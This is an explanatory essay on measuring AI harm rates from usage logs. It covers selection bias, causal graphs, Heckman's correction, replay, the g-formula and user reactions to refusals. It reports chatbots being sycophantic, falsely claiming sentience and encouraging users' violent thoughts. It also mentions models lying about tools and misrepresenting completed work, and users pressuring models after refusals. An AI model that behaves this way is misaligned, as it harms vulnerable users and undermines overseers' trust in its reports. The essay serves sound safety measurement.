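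Williams and colleagues report that the ChatGPT forecasts in OpenAI's replay study exclude temporary chats, users who had opted out, OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, through which developers build the models into their own products. They also dropped every conversation with an attached file because their software could not handle attachments. They say that their rates best represent the traffic that remained. Their rate for violent wrongdoing under GPT-5.4, for example, may be quite wrong for an app that runs the same model through the API.

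The sample Anthropic prepared for outside researchers has similar gaps. It leaves out Team, Enterprise and API customers, and its Claude Code data come only from users who opted in, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

### Contracts, deletions and bans

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes such an arrangement for the company's API. According to the same document, Anthropic's retention terms do not cover traffic on Amazon Bedrock or on the Google-managed version of its Google Cloud service, because the cloud provider processes that data.

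Data retention terms can change quickly. When Anthropic launched its Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5, in mid-2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic explained at the time that organizations with zero retention could turn storage on only for selected workspaces. They could also stay with older models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September 2026, less than three months after the launch. A log of Fable traffic from July may therefore include organizations that are missing from an October log. If the harm rate differs between the two logs, the change in which organizations they include could be the cause.

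Deletion can also inflate the estimated harm rate. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic automatically deleted prompts and answers unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. Investigated conversations would then make up a large share of the remaining records, so a harm rate calculated from those records would be much too high.

Bans remove people who have already used the system. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Accounts can also be banned for breaking terms unrelated to harm, such as the rules on supported regions, so this total is not a count of harmful users. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans (3.5%), and Anthropic overturned 42,000, about one in ten of those appealed. Because so few bans were appealed, we can't tell from these figures how many were mistaken.

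When a company bans users, its log underestimates how much harm the same model would do without the bans. The bans don't bias the current harm rate, because requests that banned users never made caused no harm. But if the company removes banned accounts from its research data, it also removes the harmful conversations that led to the bans. A banned user may open another account, move to another provider or run an open-weight model privately. In the last two cases, the company's log doesn't record what the person does next.

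### Selection in a causal graph

Researchers represent these filters by adding a variable $S$ to the causal graph, with $S=1$ if a conversation is in the analysed log. Anything that helps to decide whether the record is there gets an arrow into $S$:

- $X\to S$ if the analyst drops conversations with attached files.
- $A\to S$ if a retention rule covers only some models.
- $U\to S$ if people open a temporary chat because they intend harm.
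- $M\to S$ if users delete conversations in which the answer alarmed them.
- $Y\to S$ if damage leads to an investigation that preserves the record.

The log shows how often harm occurs among conversations with $S=1$. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, worked out when this is enough. From selected data alone, an analyst can recover $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of an outcome in a given context, if and only if the graph makes $Y$ and $S$ independent once $X$ is known. If they are not independent, the analyst may still succeed with further variables $Z$, such as the type of account. The log must record $Z$, another source must supply its distribution in the whole population, and $Y$ and $S$ must be independent given both $X$ and $Z$. Then

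$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z,S=1)\,P(z\mid x).$$

In *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2016) treat selection together with confounding. To recover a causal effect, the analyst needs variables that block the back-door paths and separate selection from the outcome.

Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100,000 of them on sensitive subjects. People opt out or use temporary chats more often for sensitive subjects, so the log contains 60% of everyday conversations and only 20% of sensitive ones.

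| | All conversations | In the log | Harmful, all | Harmful, in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday subjects | 900,000 | 540,000 | 90 | 54 |
| Sensitive subjects | 100,000 | 20,000 | 160 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 560,000 | 250 | 86 |

The true rate is 25 per 100,000, but the rate in the log is 15. The company can correct the estimate if it knows that sensitive subjects make up 10% of all conversations, perhaps because an automated classifier counts subjects without storing any text. The log's rates are 10 per 100,000 for everyday subjects and 160 for sensitive ones, so weighting them by their shares of all conversations gives $0.9\times10+0.1\times160=25$.

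The correction works because, within each subject, harmful conversations are as likely to be in the log as harmless ones. If instead people who intend harm are especially careful, and only 8 of the 160 harmful conversations on sensitive subjects reach the log, the log's rate for these subjects is 40 per 100,000. The corrected overall rate is then $0.9\times10+0.1\times40=13$, about half the true rate. The log would look nearly the same if the true rate for sensitive subjects were 40 and people who intend harm were no more careful than other users, so no analysis of the log can distinguish the two situations.

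The size of the error follows a simple rule. Let $\rho_1$ be the probability that a harmful conversation is in the log and $\rho_0$ the same probability for a harmless one. When harm is rare,

$$\theta_{\text{log}}=\frac{\rho_1\theta}{\rho_1\theta+\rho_0(1-\theta)}\approx\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_0}\,\theta.$$

For the sensitive subjects in the second case, $\rho_1$ is 5% and $\rho_0$ is 20%, so the harm rate in the log is a quarter of the true rate. A company often knows what share of its traffic is missing from the log, which roughly gives $\rho_0$, but it does not know $\rho_1$. Without further assumptions, it can only place wide bounds on the true rate.

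### What replay can still recover

Replay avoids part of this problem if the outcome is harmful output. The new model writes its own replies, so it doesn't matter whether users deleted conversations because of the old model's last reply. The user's intent also doesn't change how a grader judges a reply to a given context. Selection then affects only which contexts are available and how often each one occurs. If poisoners use temporary chats but nurses ask the same questions in ordinary ones, the company can replay the nurses' conversations and give them more weight.

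To do this, the company needs to know how common such questions are in the missing traffic, and the log must contain at least some similar questions. If the analyst dropped every conversation with attached files, the second requirement isn't met for those conversations. For each filter, the table lists what a company would need to correct a rate of harmful output.

| Missing from the log | Arrow into $S$ | What a correction would need |
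|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out | $U\to S$ | Counts of subjects that include these users |
| Temporary chats | $U\to S$ and $X\to S$ | The same counts, and similar requests in ordinary chats |
| Conversations with files | $X\to S$ | A sample of such conversations |
| Zero-retention customers | Contract $\to S$ | Grading or counting before the text disappears |
| Records of banned accounts | $Y\to S$ | The removed records |
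| People who use other providers or open-weight models | $U\to S$ | Data from outside the company |

CX Today reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. If such a system kept totals of what it flagged, an analyst could estimate a harm rate for zero-retention customers. But without stored text, nobody could later check the labels or replay the conversations with a new model.

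Replay does not help estimate caused harm. If nurses and poisoners ask the same question but the log contains only the nurses, the estimated rate of damage for that question will be wrong, whatever weight the analyst gives the question.

### Heckman's correction

Economists have a method for cases where something unrecorded affects both selection and the outcome. The standard example is women's wages, which researchers observe only for women who have jobs. Women who could earn more may be more likely to take a job, so the observed wages are not typical of what all women could earn. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979) deals with this by modelling selection and the outcome together:

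$$S=1\ \text{ if }\ \gamma^{\top}Z+v>0,\qquad Y=\beta^{\top}X+\varepsilon.$$

Here $v$ and $\varepsilon$ stand for the unrecorded influences on selection and on the outcome. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, $v$ has variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average outcome among the selected cases is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,Z,S=1]=\beta^{\top}X+r\sigma\,\frac{\phi(\gamma^{\top}Z)}{\Phi(\gamma^{\top}Z)},$$

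where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction, called the inverse Mills ratio, is large for cases that were unlikely to be selected. The researcher first estimates $\gamma$ from everybody, selected or not, then calculates the ratio for each selected case and includes it in the regression as an extra variable. Its coefficient absorbs the selection bias.

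A company could try this correction for users who opt out, because it knows which accounts opted out and has some information about every account, such as country and subscription. It would also want a variable that affects opting out but has no other connection with harm, such as how prominently the privacy setting was displayed, if the company had varied that at random. Without such a variable, the correction relies on the exact curve of the inverse Mills ratio, which comes from the assumption of normality, not from the data.

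That assumption is particularly risky for rare harm. Suppose the true rate is 25 per 100,000 and the log contains 80% of conversations. In a version of the model for yes-or-no outcomes, the logged rate is about 12 per 100,000 if the correlation between the unrecorded influences is −0.3, and about 4 if it is −0.5. To correct the rate, the analyst must therefore know the correlation quite precisely, and also how it affects the most extreme 0.025% of cases, where there is little data to check the normal curve. The method also needs some information about everyone who was not selected, and the company has none about people who use an open-weight model at home.

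Compared with the graphical approach, Heckman's correction allows hidden intent to drive selection, but it requires strong assumptions about how the hidden influences are distributed. The graphical results of Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl hold for any distribution, so they often show that a rate cannot be recovered.

### Volunteers' chats against production traffic

The best empirical test of selection uses WildChat, the public collection mentioned earlier. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and collected a million conversations from people who agreed to their publication. Unlike today's ChatGPT users, these people volunteered, knew that strangers might read their chats, and used older models. OpenAI's researchers had recent models write new responses to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in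 real traffic.

The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories, whose rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. In that comparison, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat conversations and in real use, even though no model was known to do this when those conversations took place.

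The forecasts were much less accurate in the six categories most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. The multiplicative errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. These were raw ratios, which become enormous when a forecast is close to zero, so the 37 is hard to compare with the averages above. Worse forecasts for these categories are unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting, whereas agents often work through long tasks with many tools.

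For ordinary chat, then, conversations from volunteers two or three years earlier showed roughly which failures were common and which were rare among the actual users. This helps outside researchers, who cannot see private logs. But the period, the product and the available tools also differed, so the test does not isolate the effect of volunteering, and an analyst could not use it to estimate how much a typical opt-out setting changes a harm rate.

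The test is much weaker evidence about concealed misuse. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with their filtered traffic, which contains no temporary chats and no users who had opted out. A careful criminal would probably avoid both collections. By the rule above, the rate from WildChat is roughly the true rate multiplied by $\rho_1/\rho_0$ for volunteers, and the benchmark is the true rate multiplied by the corresponding ratio for ChatGPT users in the filtered traffic. Comparing the two rates shows only whether the ratios are similar. If both ratios are one quarter, the forecast will match the benchmark, but the true rate will be four times as high as either.

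If its privacy terms allowed, OpenAI could test this more directly by automatically grading a random sample of temporary chats and keeping only the totals. This would still miss people who had gone elsewhere.

### Logs from people who report harm

Some conversations are collected because harm occurred. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found these people through a survey, a support group and journalists. A language model labelled each message using 28 codes, such as whether a user expressed a delusion or the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

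More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One of the users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

None of these figures is a harm rate for chatbots. Moore and colleagues were studying delusions and excluded logs that showed no sign of them, so the share of users with delusions is 100% by design. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages, but this cannot be compared with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, because the 15.5% covers only messages from people selected for having delusions. The large number of messages can also make the percentages look more precise than they are. The study averages more than 20,000 messages per person but covers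 only 19 people, and one very long conversation can strongly affect a percentage. People who remain convinced of a delusion are probably also missing from the study, because they would not regard it as harm.

Write $F$ for a feature of the conversation, such as a claim of sentience. Moore and colleagues measured how common various features are among harmed users, but a company wants to know how likely harm is when the feature is present:

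$$P(\text{harm}\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid \text{harm})\;P(\text{harm})}{P(F)}.$$

The collection gives an idea of $P(F\mid\text{harm})$ but contains no information about the other two terms. A random sample of ordinary conversations would supply $P(F)$. The ratio $P(F\mid\text{harm})/P(F)$ would show how much more common harm is with the feature than on average, provided that the 19 people are typical of those harmed. Epidemiologists use a similar comparison in case-control studies. The comparison can identify a risk factor, but it does not give a rate unless the overall frequency of the harm is also known.

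Such logs can show how harm develops. In this collection, expressions of romantic interest tended to occur close to claims that the chatbot was sentient, and much longer conversations tended to follow them. Moore and colleagues note that these themes could either promote excessive use or result from it. A company could add the pattern to its own grader as a category and measure how often it occurs in ordinary traffic.

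### Threat reports

Companies also publish cases of deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion and fraud. It warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and describes them as the most notable and novel ones Anthropic has found. For a case to appear, Anthropic had to at least detect it and consider it worth publishing, so the report leaves out undetected misuse and routine scams that would have taught readers nothing new.

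Comparisons between models are unreliable for the same reason. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers), none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos-class models. For cyberattacks, Anthropic credits these models' safeguards, and may well be right. But Fable 5 was available for only about the last third of the period, and attackers who can defeat stronger safeguards may also be harder to detect.

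A larger sample selected in the same way would have the same problem. In another study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over a year, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk from high-risk actors. But its own safeguards and investigators had found all of these accounts. If skilled attackers usually escape detection unless they attempt something serious, the relation between skill and risk will be different among banned accounts than among all attackers.

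Analysts can still use threat reports to find where a log is likely to be incomplete. Some of the extortionists in the September report stole other companies' keys for AI services and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack more organizations. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate business customer. An analyst who excluded API traffic would miss this kind of misuse, and one who assumed that business customers were harmless would overlook the possibility that attackers were using their accounts.

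### Contractors without safeguards

A company can also lose track of traffic by accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed one such case, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes it in detail. Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic. About 50,000 people had access, most could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

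The cause was a flag intended for internal use, which switched off both the blocking of suspicious traffic and its recording for review. Anybody who counted recorded alerts would have found none, but only because the flag had stopped the recording. Because the same flag turned off the classifiers and kept the conversations out of the monitoring data, that data contained no examples of what happened with the classifiers off.

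Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human message from the period for harmful biological content. This flagged 1,197 high-risk transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences, which left 62. That is reassuringly few, although the true number depends on how many dangerous requests Sonnet 5 missed. The search also covered only what people wrote, so it didn't measure how many of the model's answers were harmful.

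The result also cannot represent ordinary customers, because much of what contractors type is assigned work. Some contractors could also have sought the job for its access. According to Constantin, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 one of its vendors could probably have hired someone planning an attack, most likely for a role testing the model's defences. In the graph, this kind of selection is an arrow from intent to $S$, and no reweighting of the monitored log can correct it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes Anthropic's main worry as the likelihood that similar mistakes exist.

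## When users change their behaviour in response to the model

Opt-outs, deletions and bans remove past conversations from model A's log. The log also lacks conversations that will take place only once people talk to model B. Suppose model A refuses a request and the user asks why. If model B had answered the request, the user might have asked for more detail or closed the window instead, and model A's log doesn't contain either reaction.

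Messages that react to an earlier answer make up much of a chatbot's traffic. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat by type. About 27% opened a conversation, and 31% were new attempts at an earlier request. New attempts therefore made up 43% of follow-up messages.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, distinguishes static evaluation, which uses fixed histories, from interactive evaluation, in which a model's choices affect its later inputs. Replay is static because, from the second turn on, model B receives a history containing model A's answers and the user's reactions to them.

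Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured how much a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. They had simulated users reveal a task piece by piece, then replayed the same user messages with the model's earlier answers replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, the average final score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one answer at a time. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of the improvements may be luck, because the model rewrote all its later answers each time, but a check on one model found a gain beyond luck. The tasks included coding and arithmetic. By design, the estimates exclude any change in what the user would have said.

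### Weighting whole conversations

Write $X_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$, $M_t$ for the answer, and $H_t$ for everything up to and including $X_t$. Under model A, a conversation of $T$ turns has probability

$$P(x_1)\,\pi_A(m_1\mid h_1)\,P(x_2\mid h_1,m_1)\,\pi_A(m_2\mid h_2)\cdots\pi_A(m_T\mid h_T).$$

The factors $P(x_{t+1}\mid h_t,m_t)$ describe how users respond to what they have read. If people respond to the same text in the same way whichever model wrote it, these factors are identical under model B and cancel when we divide one probability by the other. What remains is the trajectory importance weight,

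$$w_{1:T}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_B(M_t\mid H_t)}{\pi_A(M_t\mid H_t)},$$

and the average of $w_{1:T}\,Y$ over model A's log estimates the share of model B's conversations that end in harm.

The g-formula gives the same quantity by assembling model B's conversations from their parts:

$$\theta_B=\sum P(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_B(m_t\mid h_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(x_{t+1}\mid h_t,m_t)\;\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h_T,m_T],$$

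where the sum runs over all possible messages and answers. James Robins introduced it in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, for workers exposed to a hazard over many years. Workers in poor health tended to leave their jobs, which ended their exposure, and earlier exposure could itself have affected who left. A chatbot user's second message has a similar double role, because the first answer influences it and it influences the second answer. If an analyst leaves the message out of an ordinary regression, it confounds the effect of the second answer. If the analyst includes it, the regression removes part of the effect of the first. *gfoRmula*, which describes a software package for the method, explains that conventional regression cannot adjust properly for this kind of feedback, whereas the g-formula can.

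Suppose 100,000 conversations open with the same borderline request. Model A refuses it 90% of the time and model B 20% of the time, and otherwise both give a harmless general explanation. Half of the users who get a refusal ask again, compared with 10% of those who get an explanation. When asked again, model A gives a harmful answer 2% of the time and model B 4% of the time.

| | Model A's log | Model B replayed on that log | Model B with its own users |
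|---|---|---|---|
| Users who ask again | 46,000 | 46,000 | 18,000 |
| Harmful second answers | 920 | 1,840 | 720 |

Replay predicts twice as many harmful answers, but the number falls by a fifth because fewer users have a reason to ask again. The g-formula gives the correct rate. *Hypothetical Estimands in Clinical Trials* shows that the formula can be written as nested averages, which lets the analyst work backwards from the last turn. The chance of harm is 4% once a user asks again. Given how often users do so, it is 2% after a refusal and 0.4% after an explanation. Averaging over model B's first answers gives $0.2\times2\%+0.8\times0.4\%=0.72\%$.

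Trajectory weights also give an estimate of 720. In model A's log, 900 of the harmful conversations began with a refusal and have a weight of 0.44 each, and 20 began with an explanation and have a weight of 16 each. Those 20 conversations contribute 44% of the estimate, so the estimate would vary a lot from month to month.

With free text, the weights for whole conversations are far more uneven and leave almost none of the log usable. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* therefore evaluates each turn separately and does not claim an unbiased estimate over long conversations. The g-formula avoids the weights but requires data on how users react to answers like model B's. An analyst can have another language model play the user, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on how closely that model imitates real users.

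*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training chatbots, proposes deploying the current model for days or weeks and using the logged conversations, instead of simulated users, to predict how well each answer tends to turn out. A company could use such a predictor to estimate the chance of eventual harm if model B wrote one answer and model A wrote all the later ones. The estimate would account for how users react to that single change, provided that the log contains similar answers.

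### An aim revealed bit by bit

Both formulas rely on a condition called sequential ignorability. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, define it for any series of decisions. For a chatbot, it means that at every turn, once we know the recorded history, the answer is independent of what the user would go on to do after any possible series of answers:

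$$M_t\perp\{X_{t+1}(m_{1:t}),\dots,Y(m_{1:T})\}\mid H_t.$$

Here $Y(m_{1:T})$ is the outcome that would follow if the user received the answers $m_1,\dots,m_T$.

A user's unrecorded aim can violate the condition as their messages gradually reveal it. Suppose 1,000 people send the same third message, asking which dose of a sedative is dangerous, and 100 of them want to hurt somebody. The earlier messages of 80 of these 100 people, and of 20 of the other 900, contain a worrying hint. The model gives the dose to 10% of the people whose messages contain a hint and to 90% of the rest. Half of the ill-intentioned people who learn the dose use it.

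An analyst who looks only at the third message finds 820 people who received the dose and 13 cases of damage, a rate of 1.6%. If all 1,000 had received it, there would have been 50 cases, or 5%. The estimate is too low because the model usually refused the people most likely to do damage.

Conditioning on all three messages corrects this. Damage follows 4 of the 10 answers given after a hint and 9 of the 810 given without one. Weighting these rates by each group's share of people, 10% and 90%, gives an estimate of 5%. The analyst still doesn't know who was ill-intentioned, but the log contains all the evidence of intent that was available to the model.

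The correction fails if the hint was in an earlier chat that reached the model through an unlogged memory feature. It also fails if users can regenerate an answer and the log keeps only the last version. Someone who wants the dose will regenerate more often than someone who is just curious, so the stored answer depends on the user's aim even when the recorded history is the same. For similar reasons, Jin and Syrgkanis limit their assumption about users and outputs to a single round.

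Small violations can add up over a conversation. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, a hidden coin toss determines the outcome and the decisions have no effect. A decision-maker who can see the coin chooses option 1 slightly more often when it shows heads. A parameter $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the hidden factor shifts the odds of a decision. With $\Gamma=2$, the decision-maker chooses option 1 59% of the time after heads and 41% after tails. Among records with ten choices of option 1 in a row, heads is $\Gamma^{10/2}=32$ times as common as tails. An analyst who doesn't know about the coin would conclude that always choosing option 1 leads to the "heads" outcome 97% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

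If the hidden factor affects only one decision, Namkoong and colleagues can calculate much more useful worst-case bounds. They apply this to simulated sepsis patients. An unrecorded illness may influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, but later treatment follows recorded measurements. Chatbot use has a similar structure if users choose a model once, at the start. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies bounds for processes with no fixed end. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) considers hidden states that change over time along with the recorded ones.

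Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, try to recover the exact answer instead of a range. They treat observations before and after a decision as two imperfect readings of the same hidden state, and use how the readings vary together to work out the effect of the decisions without seeing the state. The method inverts a matrix, which is possible only if the earlier reading helps predict the later one. If it predicts the later one only weakly, the estimates become very imprecise. For example, if worrying messages follow 12% of earlier worrying messages and 10% of harmless ones, inverting the matrix means dividing by the difference, 0.02, which multiplies sampling errors by about 50.

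A company with complete logs may not need these methods to estimate harmful output, because the logs record everything that influenced the model's answers. It still needs to know how users will react to model B.

### Retries and the choice of denominator

Suppose 1,000 users want the same harmful answer, and each keeps asking until they get it or give up. Model A gives the answer in 10% of attempts, and users give up after five. Model B gives it in 5% of attempts, but users now try up to ten times, perhaps because they have heard that persistence works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

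| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers per attempt | 10% | 5% |
| Most attempts per user | 5 | 10 |
| Total attempts | 4,095 | 8,025 |
| Users who succeed | 410 (41%) | 401 (40%) |

The rate per turn has halved, but the rate per user has barely changed. Replaying model A's 4,095 attempts with model B would produce about 205 harmful answers, roughly half the number it actually produced. If users had still given up after five attempts, 23% would have succeeded.

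Real attempts are not independent. If a model always answers the same tenth of users and never answers the rest, retrying leaves the rate per user at 10%. An analyst can check for this by calculating the compliance rate separately for each attempt. If $p_j$ is the rate on attempt $j$ among users who have had only refusals so far, the chance of success within $k$ attempts is $1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-p_j)$, provided that users who give up early are no different from those who continue. People also retry in new conversations, so the analyst has to link attempts by account.

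Which denominator to use depends on the question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How does the model respond to a given request? | Harmful answers per turn, in the same contexts for each model |
| How likely is a determined user to succeed? | Users with at least one success, among those who tried, over a stated period |
| How many ordinary users encounter harm? | Users with at least one harmful answer, among all active users, over a stated period |
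| How much harmful material does the system produce? | The total number of harmful answers, with no denominator |

When users seek dangerous instructions, one success may be all they need, so the rate per turn can be very misleading. The total number of successes matters more for harms like fraud, where every extra message can reach another victim.

### How people react to refusals

The best log evidence comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, who compared what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. He used two public log collections and adjusted for the content and riskiness of the request. He could measure the effect precisely for 13 combinations of model and traffic. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. He found no clear effect in the other six.

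Most people who continued after a refusal kept pursuing their request. Of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to pressure or manipulate the model into complying. Such attempts appeared in 6.5% of messages sent after the model had complied. Refusals therefore drive some people away and lead many of the others to try again. The study stops at the user's second message, so it doesn't show how many attempts people make.

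The reactions also depended on who was using the model. A refusal by GPT-4o made users 7.6 points less likely to send another message in general traffic, but only 2.9 points less likely in a sample chosen for risky requests. Refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to make people 8.2 points more likely to continue, although this estimate was very uncertain. It fell to 1.9 points when Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, which suggests that a group of unusually persistent people was responsible. Most of the models are old, and he warns that the users in these research collections include many enthusiasts and testers, so a company should not apply the figures to its own product.

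*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) used the same two public sources and found that refusals were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback or in randomly chosen turns, which suggests that refusals are not the main thing people complain about. That study looked at feedback of all kinds, whereas Kireyev examined risky requests, where a refusal is more likely to be the reason for a complaint.

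A log seldom shows why people leave. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that a person may end a conversation because they got what they wanted or because they gave up. They may also have taken the request to another provider. In a survey of 237 people, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that users routinely keep two or three AI platforms, which suggests that switching is easy. The survey doesn't show how often refusals cause people to switch, and one company's log can't.

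### When one simulated turn may not be enough

Williams and colleagues call their replay method a "single-turn approximation" and say it may miss how users and models adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This result is plausible for harms that depend mostly on one request, such as a hateful joke, especially when the old and new models behave alike. It is less reassuring for harms that build up over a conversation or depend on the user's persistence.

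Changes in user behaviour may well affect the rate of emotional reliance. The observed rate for GPT-5.4 was about three times the replay forecast, and prefix error can explain only part of that gap. Such changes may also affect the rate of delusions, since a chatbot can encourage a delusion slightly more with each answer.

Models that give similar first replies in a conversation about suicide can behave very differently later on. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. When the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations. The user then declined up to ten times. The least persistent chatbot nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while the most persistent continued through an average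 of 9.94 refusals. In all five pairs of successive versions, the newer one was less persistent.

How persistently a chatbot recommends outside help is not by itself a measure of its safety. After a change of subject, the most persistent chatbot, Gemini 3.7 Flash, hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. The four Claude models rarely kept recommending outside help, but while the user was declining help, they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply.

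Replay would probably reveal the initial difference, because almost any model's log contains conversations in which the chatbot recommends help and the user declines. Differences in later turns are harder to detect. If model A keeps recommending help and model B instead offers itself as the user's support, model A's log contains few conversations like the ones model B would go on to have. A single simulated reply cannot show whether the user becomes more isolated or eventually accepts help. Neither can the scripted test, because its user gave the same replies whatever the chatbot wrote.

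### Reactions beyond one conversation

Refusals can displace harmful use to another provider. Suppose 410 of 1,000 determined users succeed with model A, but only 100 succeed with a stricter model B. Half of those who fail try elsewhere, and 60% of those who try succeed. This adds 177 successes for model A and 270 for model B, bringing the totals to 587 and 370. Successes in the company's log fall by 76%, but the number of people who get the answer somewhere falls by only 37%. Conversely, a more permissive model may attract people who would have succeeded elsewhere, in which case the company's log will overstate the overall increase.

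One person may also run several accounts. If someone makes one attempt from each of 20 accounts, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the success rate per account is 5% but the person's chance of at least one success is 64%. The accounts also interfere with one another, because what the person learns from one account affects what they ask from the next. In a randomized experiment, such a person might have accounts assigned to both models and resend to model B every request that model A refuses. Model B's measured harm rate would then depend partly on how often model A refuses.

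Statistical methods can deal with some of the consequences. Kireyev grouped conversations by user when he calculated the uncertainty of his GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate, which made the standard error 6.55 times as large. The 29,936 conversations were therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones. As he notes, this corrects the stated uncertainty but not the interference. He also relied on internet addresses to group the conversations, so a person who used several addresses could be counted as several users.

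Finally, a new model can change the traffic as a whole. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term performative prediction in 2020, studied what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data shaped by the previous version. They proved that, under certain conditions, retraining converges on one model if the data change only slightly when the model changes. That model is the best one for the data its own use produces, but a different model might do better on the data that it would produce. A company that adjusts its safeguards every month to the previous month's misuse is in a similar loop. Its safeguards may stop changing because they suit the remaining traffic, even if a different set would lead to less harm.

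Even a small change in users' behaviour can matter when harm is rare. If a new model changes at most a share $\delta$ of the traffic, the rate of harmful output after release can differ from the rate under assignment by at most $\delta$. With $\delta=1\%$, the difference could be as large as 1,000 per 100,000, which is 40 times a harm rate of 25 per 100,000. Reaching that limit would require every changed conversation to be harmful, but the rate would roughly double if only one in 40 were.

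A company can measure how its traffic changed after a release, but it cannot attribute the whole change to the model. Williams and colleagues mention other reasons usage shifts, including world events, seasonal patterns and new third-party tools. If requests for phishing emails rise in the month after a release, the new model may have attracted them, or such requests may have risen at every provider.

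## From harmful outputs to harm caused

If requests for phishing emails rise after a release, more people may be losing money, but the usage log can't show whether they are. Some of the emails are never sent, and some of the senders would have written one without the system. The harm a system causes is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and a log covers at most what happened.

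### Choosing the alternative

"Otherwise" can mean several things. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017), a paper about evidence in court, uses the example of a woman who takes two aspirins for a headache and recovers. She might instead have taken none, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head. The effect of the two aspirins has no precise meaning until somebody picks one of these alternatives for comparison. For a chatbot's answer, the alternative may be a different output, a refusal or no AI system at all.

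Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about an extreme diet, all get a frank answer, and 200 of them fall ill. The other rows of the table show what would have happened to the same people.

| What the 10,000 people get | People who fall ill | Extra cases due to the frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 200 | |
| More careful answer | 150 | 50 |
| Refusal | 170 | 30 |
| No AI system | 180 | 20 |

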